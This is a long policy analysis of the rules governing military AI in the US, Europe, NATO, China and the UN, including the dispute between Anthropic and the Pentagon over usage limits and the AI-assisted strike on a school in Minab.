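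Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones are also exempt, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. The last exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which would include some kinds of jamming.

The exemption for defence is reasonable, since a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. But during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistakenly shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Shooting down a rival's aircraft by mistake during a crisis could start a war.

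Every other autonomous weapon needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further input.

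Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. Having assessed plans at the first stage, the reviewers now look for trained operators, a completed legal review, realistic tests that include enemy interference, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets later change substantially, it goes through both stages again.

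The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber tools, so a program that attacked a satellite shared by a rival's conventional and nuclear forces would need no review under it. It also leaves out systems that are not weapons, such as software that recommends targets.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the CCW in 2018 that the appropriate level can differ between weapons and between functions of the same weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The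 2023 version also does neither.

In practice, a commander can exercise this judgement before launch. This flexibility is useful because the same rule has to work for a missile interceptor and a slow underwater drone, but it gives a reviewer very few grounds for rejecting a weapon. Even the basic categories are disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

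Any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires. A waiver removes the two approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the general requirement for human judgement. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic criticised both the waiver and the lack of transparency around it. Human Rights Watch (2023) also raised the problem that the United States loses exclusive control over any of these weapons it sends abroad.

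Congress requires the department to notify it of changes to the directive and to report annually on the autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. The public does not normally see which weapons were approved or whether any were rejected.

### The 2024 memorandum and the law on nuclear weapons

President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. Its accompanying framework covers the use of AI by defence and intelligence agencies generally, not only in weapons. It prohibits agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights. Agencies also may not remove the human from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. They may use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they have tested it rigorously and trained staff oversee the estimate.

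Agencies may go ahead with other uses, classed as "high-impact", but must assess the risks, test the system, train its operators and keep a human responsible. One high-impact category is AI used to work on sensitive biological or chemical material that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon, so the rules are one of the few security instruments that address both biological misuse and military escalation. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the extra safeguards.

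It is unclear how far agencies still follow the memorandum. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that led to it and told officials to review what agencies had done under that order. The administration does not appear to have publicly rescinded the memorandum, but its own military AI strategy has very different priorities.

The nuclear weapons provision in the defence act for fiscal 2025 is firmer, because only Congress can repeal it. It establishes a US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. However, this statement of policy comes with no penalty or inspector. It also deals mostly with the orders that follow a decision, and much less with the warnings and analysis that lead to one.

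### The January 2026 strategy and the new defence bill

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in January 2026 that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not fully share its users' aims. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within about a month of their public release. He also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and set up a body that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so on paper the body could waive its requirements.

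That makes the Senate's plan to put the directive into law more important. The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would write the senior review into law and spell out what human judgement requires (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) trace part of this language to Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

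The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, and ban AI and autonomous systems from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. The committee gave an important testing role to an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the tests will probably be slow or superficial.

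Negotiators from both chambers released a compromise text on 8 December 2026, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. *FY27 NDAA*, the House Armed Services Committee's summary, says the bill will speed up autonomous systems and mentions no limits on AI. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that the compromise sets no limits on the war with Iran. The Senate committee's safeguards are therefore best treated as proposals until they appear in a signed act.

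| American text | What it adds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Two senior approvals for most autonomous weapons | In force, but the department can change or waive it |
| 2024 memorandum and framework | Banned and high-impact uses of AI | No public rescission known; unclear whether agencies still apply it |
| Nuclear provision, fiscal 2025 | Human action in carrying out a nuclear decision | In force as a statement of policy |
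| AI strategy, January 2026 | Faster adoption and "any lawful use" contracts | In force |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 | Senior review in statute, incident records, ban on AI launch decisions | Not law |

The department is reorganising to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that on 30 September Hegseth announced a command for drone operations. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported that by early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it. The Senate committee had recommended a similar command responsible for joint training and doctrine. Training and doctrine documents define what "appropriate" means in practice for a soldier, so whoever writes them may have more influence than the senior reviewers.

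### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's 2022 policy states that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", a requirement about as flexible as the American one. Britain also promises to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, whatever AI it uses in its strategic systems. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence turned its general principles into an internal rulebook, under which parts of the ministry appoint senior officers responsible for AI. This should make it easier to find out who approved a system, though the ministry still checks its own compliance.

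NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. It updated its AI strategy in 2024. Members still keep their own rules, and if those rules differ, the alliance may struggle to agree on a target in a crisis. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, the American decision-support system, for its operational headquarters, so any weakness in that software could now affect the alliance as well as the United States.

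China has published diplomatic positions but does not appear to have published anything as detailed as Directive 3000.09. In a 2022 paper for the CCW talks, it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features, including being impossible to switch off and learning beyond what humans expect. If a weapon must have all five to qualify, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy. China also says that humans should keep control of weapons, but without a published procedure, outsiders cannot tell which Chinese officer must approve what. That could make it much harder for a rival to judge whether a Chinese drone acted on orders.

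### The terms Anthropic would not drop

A contract can limit how a military uses AI even where the government has set no rule. A supplier that discovers a breach can sue or stop providing the service. But the supplier may be unable to see what happens on a classified network, and the contract binds only the two parties, so the customer can go to a competitor.

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, the prohibitions concerned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

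Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, a label that officials normally associate with foreign adversaries. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended on 2 September.

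The label ended a contract and also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the first designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

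On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation two to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude in its systems as a risk covered by a 2018 procurement security law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

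The two rulings can both stand because they concern different powers. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic disagreed with the second ruling and was considering further review. As of early December, no later decision appears to have reversed it, so the Pentagon is in the stronger position. A supplier that insists on limits now risks losing both the defence ministry and defence contractors as customers.

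### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified use within hours of Anthropic's deadline. The agreement lets the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the published contract language says they may not independently direct autonomous weapons where existing law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept control of the models' safety features and limited the deal to cloud servers, which keeps its models out of the weapons. After criticism, it added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

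Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems, and Google reportedly accepted similar terms in April. According to press accounts, Google's contract says the parties do not intend the AI to be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful military decisions.

| Supplier | Basic permission | Limit on autonomous weapons | Who decides what the limit means |
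|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | National security uses with two exceptions | A contractual ban | Either party could invoke the contract |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No independent direction where existing rules require human control | Chiefly the department, though OpenAI controls its safety features |
| xAI | All lawful purposes | None made public | The department |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | A statement of intent | The department |

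The OpenAI clause differs from Anthropic's ban because a promise to follow Directive 3000.09 does not keep the model out of autonomous weapons. The directive lets the department develop and use such weapons after a review, and the department, which wrote the directive, can also rewrite it. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, which would protect it against later changes. Whether that protection would survive a dispute is uncertain, particularly as the public has seen only extracts of the contract.

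### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case begins with accountability, because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money, but neither can remove the chief executive of an AI company. Officers also need to know that a tool will work. If each supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a staff officer in a crisis might have to work out which model would answer which question. In a supportive legal commentary, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) takes the central point to be that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

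Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which a developer is well placed to judge. He also argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can lawfully buy data about Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of almost anyone's life. A contract that allows "any lawful use" therefore offers little protection against uses that legislators have not yet considered.

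The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. A government should have the final say over how its forces fight, and it can exercise that authority by buying from another supplier. A company should be free to decline, as a chemical manufacturer may decline to supply lethal injection drugs. It is harder to settle what the government may do after a refusal. The Pentagon's argument supports removing Claude from military systems, but not punishing the company for its views, which the San Francisco judge found the government had done.

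Limits set by suppliers are a poor way to prevent escalation, even when the supplier is right. They depend on a few executives, and competitors were ready to accept looser terms within a day. None of the disputed terms addressed bad advice in a crisis, so even a contract that banned autonomous weapons would have let a general ask Claude whether to strike first. Congress is better placed to set these limits, and the Senate committee's June draft included much of what Anthropic had wanted on weapons. The Arms Control Association found the draft less specific on surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

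### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Anthropic's deadline. Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, although planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before.

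One of them was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission put the deaths at 157 and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Early press reports said the building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base.

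Bloomberg has published the fullest account of the strike on an Iranian school, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises that account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that overstates its findings. The account attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts that included the office for protecting civilians, and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek adds that people ignored warnings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

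Palantir denies that its software caused the error and says there is no evidence that it did, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The denial is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since a program can work as designed and still recommend a school as a target if its database lists the building as a barracks. But a targeting system that does not warn its users about old data has a design problem, even if nothing malfunctioned.

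Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the strike. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June, more than three months later, that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. His answer shows a weakness in contracts as safeguards, because Anthropic had negotiated for months over how the military could use its model and still could not say whether or how the military had used it in the strike.

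The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, the Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings of the investigation the same month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. The public therefore does not know what Maven displayed, how old the image was, how long anyone looked at it or whether the software indicated any uncertainty.

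### The rule that should have caught the error

Directive 3000.09 would not have stopped the strike. Maven recommends targets and is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it. A Tomahawk sent to a building that officers have approved is semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would not have applied either, assuming a person approved the target. EconoTimes reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a person did. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) relays a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

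The rule that applied was the much older duty under the law of war to verify targets. Since 2023, the Pentagon's manual has directed commanders to presume that an object is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. American forces also keep lists of places they should not strike, such as schools and hospitals. The 2024 framework's condition on AI casualty estimates might have been a second safeguard if American forces were using AI for those estimates and still following the framework.

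The lists used in targeting can go out of date whether or not AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had misidentified the building and their databases still placed the embassy at its old address. The strike killed three Chinese journalists and badly damaged relations between two nuclear powers. The same kind of error is more dangerous when software can pass it to commanders among hundreds of other recommendations. Targeting mistakes are normally treated as a matter of civilian protection, but a mistake like this could also widen a war.

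Only the military can check a target before a strike. The officers who build the target list, the lawyers who advise them and the civilian-protection staff could each have asked for a recent picture of the school. After a strike, the Pentagon's inspector general can investigate and Congress can demand documents, but neither has to publish what it learns. American courts rarely review decisions made in combat. The International Criminal Court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction, because neither Iran nor the United States is a member.

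The Senate committee's proposed records of target selection would help investigators if the final law covers decision-support software as well as weapons. A more direct remedy would be to forbid strikes on fixed buildings until a named person has examined a recent image. At an hour per target, 125 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a day, and most of the buildings had been there for years.

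## Where civil law stops and security rules begin

The EU's AI Act would not have applied if a European army had used software like Maven to propose the school in Minab as a target. The Act regulates software that ranks job applicants, but Article 2 excludes military systems. The Council of Europe's AI convention and the UN's new bodies on AI have similar limits. These limits leave military AI to be governed by armed forces' own directives, their contracts and the law of war.

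### The European exclusion

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act as it stood in July 2026. The Act leaves national security powers with the member states. It also excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a company. A third clause excludes systems outside the EU market whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes, so a defence ministry can buy such analysis from a foreign system without the Act applying. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act that month without changing the exclusion's wording.

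Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the articles, gives two reasons for excluding military, defence and national security uses of AI from the Act. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and public international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force.

The Act's military exclusion mentions only "AI systems", while its exemptions for research mention "AI systems or AI models". A system is a product built on a model that a developer has trained. The duty to test for biological risk applies to the most capable models themselves, so a company that sells one across Europe keeps that duty even if armies are among its customers. Read literally, the military exclusion does not cover a model made for one ministry and sold to nobody else, though the clause on national security powers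 probably would.

### When a system changes sides

Whether a system is "exclusively" military, defence or national security under the Act depends on how it is sold and used, not on what it was built for. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* suggests a design test by describing exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for those purposes.

Suppose an army installs a company's office chatbot on a closed network and adapts it to summarise intelligence reports. Under Recital 24, the Act does not cover the army's use, and would not even if the army had left the chatbot unchanged. The Act still covers the version the company sells to offices. If the company markets a single version to both armies and police forces, that version must comply with the Act, but the army's use of it remains exempt.

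In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects companies that supply both civilian and military markets to need two versions of their systems, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. But they could also sell one compliant version to both. That would often be cheaper, and it would bring some civilian standards into armies without changing the law.

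A military system can also move into civilian use. If the army lends its drone-image software to a fire service during a flood, even for a week, the Act applies. Recital 24 makes the organisation using the software responsible for compliance. This may be difficult for a fire service, because the training data could be classified and the Act did not require the army to keep the records a regulator might want. The fire service's duties depend on how it uses the software, and the Act places few duties on many ordinary uses.

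Besliu (2026) interviewed Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi for *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. Ajanovic thinks that checking a military system when it enters civilian use is too late. By then, regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected the data or what they assumed. Ministries could reduce the problem by requiring suppliers to keep records of both for any system the ministries might later lend or sell.

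No EU institution tracks these transfers, even for systems the EU helped fund. Besliu gives the example of FaRADAI, an €18 million project supported by the European Defence Fund on AI for military settings with little data. The Commission told her that the fund's role is limited to research and development.

The boundary between national security and ordinary policing is also unclear. In 2020 the EU's highest court held that the national security exception in EU law covers only what governments do themselves, without private companies. The AI Act's national security exclusion also covers private companies, so Vogiatzoglou thinks a future ruling could narrow it. The court also treats a threat to national security as more serious and specific than the general, permanent risks that come under public security. By that test, police preparing for biological terrorism in general probably have to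 follow the Act, while an intelligence service pursuing a particular plot probably does not, even if it uses the same software.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024, after negotiations that included the United States, Japan and Israel. Article 3 applies the convention to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, each state may either apply the convention's principles or take other suitable measures, and must declare its choice.

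The article then makes three exemptions. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. Research is exempt until a system is available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. National defence is outside the convention altogether. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) traces the defence exemption to the organisation's statute, which keeps defence out of its work. According to the report, a dual-use system stays inside the convention insofar as its intended uses are unrelated to national security.

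*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) criticises the convention's national security clause as a "blanket exemption". The clause is a little narrower than that, because states that rely on it must still obey international human rights law. But human rights courts usually act after someone has been harmed, and a crisis that nearly became a war may leave nobody with a case to bring.

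The convention will not fill the AI Act's gap on national security, because both exclude it, according to an EU text reproduced on EU Monitor. The text also describes the Act as the main EU law for implementing the convention.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any country. It writes one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year.

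The limit to non-military matters became stricter during drafting. A June 2025 draft (UN, 2025) mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing an earlier agreement. In the next draft, the resolution itself did not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. The final text extends the limit to everything the panel and the dialogue do. The limit is in the preamble rather than the numbered decisions, but officials follow it. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported that they considered military AI outside the dialogue's mandate.

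The first dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Secretary-General António Guterres still warned about "killer robots" in his opening speech, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026).

The panel had published its first findings five days earlier. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. Security is one of its seven subjects, and The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* lists biological threats among the dangers it covers. The panel can therefore study how AI might help a terrorist misuse biology, but not how AI might mislead a military commander. A government's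 secret biological weapons programme would presumably count as military and so be excluded too.

The Assembly can reconsider the mandate in a review during the session that starts in September 2027. Until then, the UN's work on military AI takes place elsewhere. UNIDIR set up a centre on AI, peace and security in summer 2026, with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), the centre planned to launch a forum on military AI on 22 October and is writing guidelines for industry. This gives companies an international place to discuss military AI, but the guidelines will be voluntary.

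### The two regimes and their institutions

The table compares the typical features of each regime.

| Question | Civil regime | Security regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | AI developers, DNA suppliers, researchers with public money | States and their armed forces; suppliers through contracts |
| What triggers a duty? | Something an outsider can often observe, such as a large training run, a release, a purchase or an accident | A hostile purpose, a type of weapon, a planned attack |
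| Who checks? | Regulators, funders and courts | Usually the state itself |
| What is the penalty? | Fines, lost funding, an order to withdraw a product | Military discipline, diplomatic pressure, rarely sanctions |
| What can the public see? | Company frameworks, summaries of tests, lists of approved suppliers | Treaties and some directives, but seldom a decision or a test result |

The last row shows why the security regime is hard to study. Governments often do not publish defence rules, so a researcher who finds none cannot tell whether they are secret or do not exist. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exclusions like the EU's across its sample and left defence rules out of its count.

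The institutions also differ greatly in what they can compel.

| Body | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents, access to a model, changes, withdrawal from the market | No authority over military use |
| California's attorney general | Penalties, through a court | No power to test models |
| US Commerce Department | Export licences, which can interrupt a service | Uncertain legal basis for remote use of models |
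| US and UK AI testing institutes | Nothing | Companies grant access voluntarily |
| UN Security Council | Laws and controls in every member state | Veto by any of five states |
| UN Secretary-General's investigators | Nothing without the host state's consent | Only alleged use of chemical or biological weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention's support unit | Nothing | Four staff and no inspectors |
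| Expert group on autonomous weapons | Nothing | Works by consensus |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Nothing | Non-military subjects only |
| Senior reviewers at the Pentagon | A halt to most new autonomous weapons | Waivers, and no review of software that only advises |

The Commission and the Commerce Department can each force a company to withdraw a frontier model, but no outside body in the table can make an army switch one off. The Security Council may be an exception, though the largest military powers can veto its decisions.

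### Whether the usual division holds

Broadly, civil law and security rules both cover biological misuse, but civil law leaves military escalation almost entirely to security rules. The civil risk lists in the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both include nuclear weapons, but they address the risk that a model helps someone make or use one, not the risk that a model gives a government bad advice on whether to launch.

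The other three risks in the EU code (cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control) bear on escalation. Testing for them gives a developer some relevant evidence, but it does not show how officers would use the model's advice. The code also calls for companies to look for further risks, including risks to public security, and a company could add escalation to its list under that heading.

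California's law is narrower, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A lawful American military strike that followed a model's bad advice would not count as a catastrophic risk, however many people it killed.

Security institutions also do a fair amount of work on biology. Defence officials belong to the task force that helps the US Commerce Department's institute test models. INHR and CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out of a dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts, including retired generals, that mainly discusses the safety of military AI. On 24 November 2026, Guterres told the Security Council that AI capabilities now within reach of states and armed groups could amplify risks in the life sciences, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails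 for AI* (2026).

The usual division is roughly right, but it makes the protection against biological misuse look more complete than it is. Civil rules restrain private people and the companies that supply them. Security Council resolution 1540 and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) reinforce those rules by requiring states to pass laws. A government that uses its own AI model for biological misuse is largely beyond the reach of civil law and is restrained mainly by the BWC, which has no inspectors.

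ABC News mentions a suggestion from September 2026 that the United States and China set up an alert system for AI safety problems that could threaten national security. The system might eventually cover both dangerous biological capabilities and malfunctioning military systems, depending on how the two governments define these problems.

### One model and two users

Suppose a European company sells a general-purpose model capable enough to come under the AI Act's strictest model rules. A man in Lyon asks it for help with a dangerous organism. The company has already had to test the model for this risk and add safeguards, which may block the request or alert its staff. The AI Office can examine that work and order changes. The man has no duties as a user under the Act, because it exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. He is still subject to French criminal law, and he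 may have to pass a DNA supplier's checks.

That same week, officers at a French headquarters consult the same model on a classified network. A rival has moved missile launchers towards a border, and the officers ask whether it is preparing to attack. The model replies that an attack within hours is likely and lists strikes that could prevent it.

The AI Act does not apply to the officers' system. The company's biological tests are irrelevant, and it may never have tested how the model behaves in a crisis. On a closed network, the company probably cannot see the officers' question. The officers have to follow their orders and the terms of the contract. If they plan a strike, they must verify the target and protect civilians, but these rules do not require them to ask how the model assessed the rival's intentions. Rules on the use of force limit when France may strike first, but a government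 that believes the warning may also believe that those rules permit a strike.

If the man in Lyon causes a death with the model's help, the company must report the incident to the AI Office. It is unclear whether the company would have to report a war started by the officers' mistake, because the mistake happened in an excluded system. The company might not find out what role its model played.

### State research, advice and open models

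The BWC allows states to study dangerous organisms for protective purposes, such as preparing vaccines and detectors. A biodefence laboratory might therefore train a biology model on data about pathogens that a commercial developer would leave out. The AI Act does not apply if the laboratory does this for national security, or if it builds the model solely for scientific research.

This gap links biological misuse to military escalation, because outsiders cannot easily tell protective research from preparation for an attack. A government that suspects a rival of designing weapons may start a programme of its own. Members of the BWC could use their annual reports to declare which biodefence laboratories train AI models on data about dangerous pathogens, without publishing the models or the data. Nobody audits these reports, but the declarations could reduce suspicion a little. In *Safeguarding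 Against Global Catastrophe*, NTI finds existing security regimes poorly equipped for AI-enabled biological threats and calls for an official international forum on them.

Civilian biology models can also fall outside the rules, as Evo 2 does. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds a similar gap for ESM3, a protein model, so the duties that might have led its developer to restrict access do not seem to apply.

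Military decision-support systems, which the rules on autonomous weapons mostly leave out, are the largest gap in governing escalation. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the AI Act will require civilian software such as tools that recommend job applicants to be designed to help human supervisors stay aware of automation bias. That requirement will not cover software that recommends military targets.

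*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes defining military AI by whether the AI takes part in targeting, advising or decisions. This definition would cover Maven. It might also cover a lot of routine staff software, so a workable rule would have to focus on advice about using force.

Civilian tests are a poor substitute for such a rule. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that capability tests of general-purpose models do not show that they are safe or fit for defence work. It quotes the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

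Open-weight models weaken both regimes. The AI Act can require a developer to test a model before publishing it, but an army that downloads the model needs no contract, so the developer has little chance to refuse military use. In 2024, Chinese researchers, some from military institutes, described an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's open Llama model, whose licence banned military use. SIPRI (2025) warns that open release of highly capable models could affect how countries compete over military AI. Developers could at least publish how such a model performs in crisis simulations, so that an army that downloads it would know about its weaknesses.

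### Whether to keep the line

Secrecy is the most practical reason to keep civil law and security rules separate. A report that shows when a command system fails would help an enemy, and each extra regulator who reads it adds to the risk of a leak. That is a good reason not to publish such reports, but a weaker reason to refuse outside checks. Parliamentary committees and auditors in several countries already examine secret intelligence work, and governments could give a small technical team similar clearance.

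The sovereignty argument is that a country's own voters should control its defence. Understandably, EU members were unlikely to let Brussels decide which software their armies may use. But this argument only establishes who should write the rules. A government that keeps this power can still adopt civilian requirements for testing, records and human oversight, and publish the parts that reveal no weakness.

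Recital 24 relies on the argument that military AI already has a suitable body of law. The law of war has detailed rules on targets and civilians, and a product regulator has little to add to them, so the argument is convincing for attacks but much less so for the advice that comes before them. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence purchasing and certification standards are "de facto mandatory". These standards may well be strict about reliability, but outsiders often cannot see whether they include tests of what happens when an officer trusts a wrong answer.

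The main argument against separating civil law from security rules is that civilian and military technology are no longer separate. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that biological capabilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly available to others, and armies now buy the same models as offices. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX told Besliu that military AI systems evolve constantly and would need continuous monitoring to meet civilian requirements. Defenders of separation can answer that a single regulator would do both jobs badly, because a civilian agency knows little about missile warning and a defence ministry should not decide what a biology student may ask a chatbot.

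That answer justifies having separate regulators, but it does not justify their withholding findings from each other. A developer could give a defence ministry the same safety report it sends to the AI Office, along with results from simulated crises. The ministry could tell the developer in confidence about failures that might also affect civilian users. Neither exchange would require amending Article 2(3), and a ministry could write both into its next contract.
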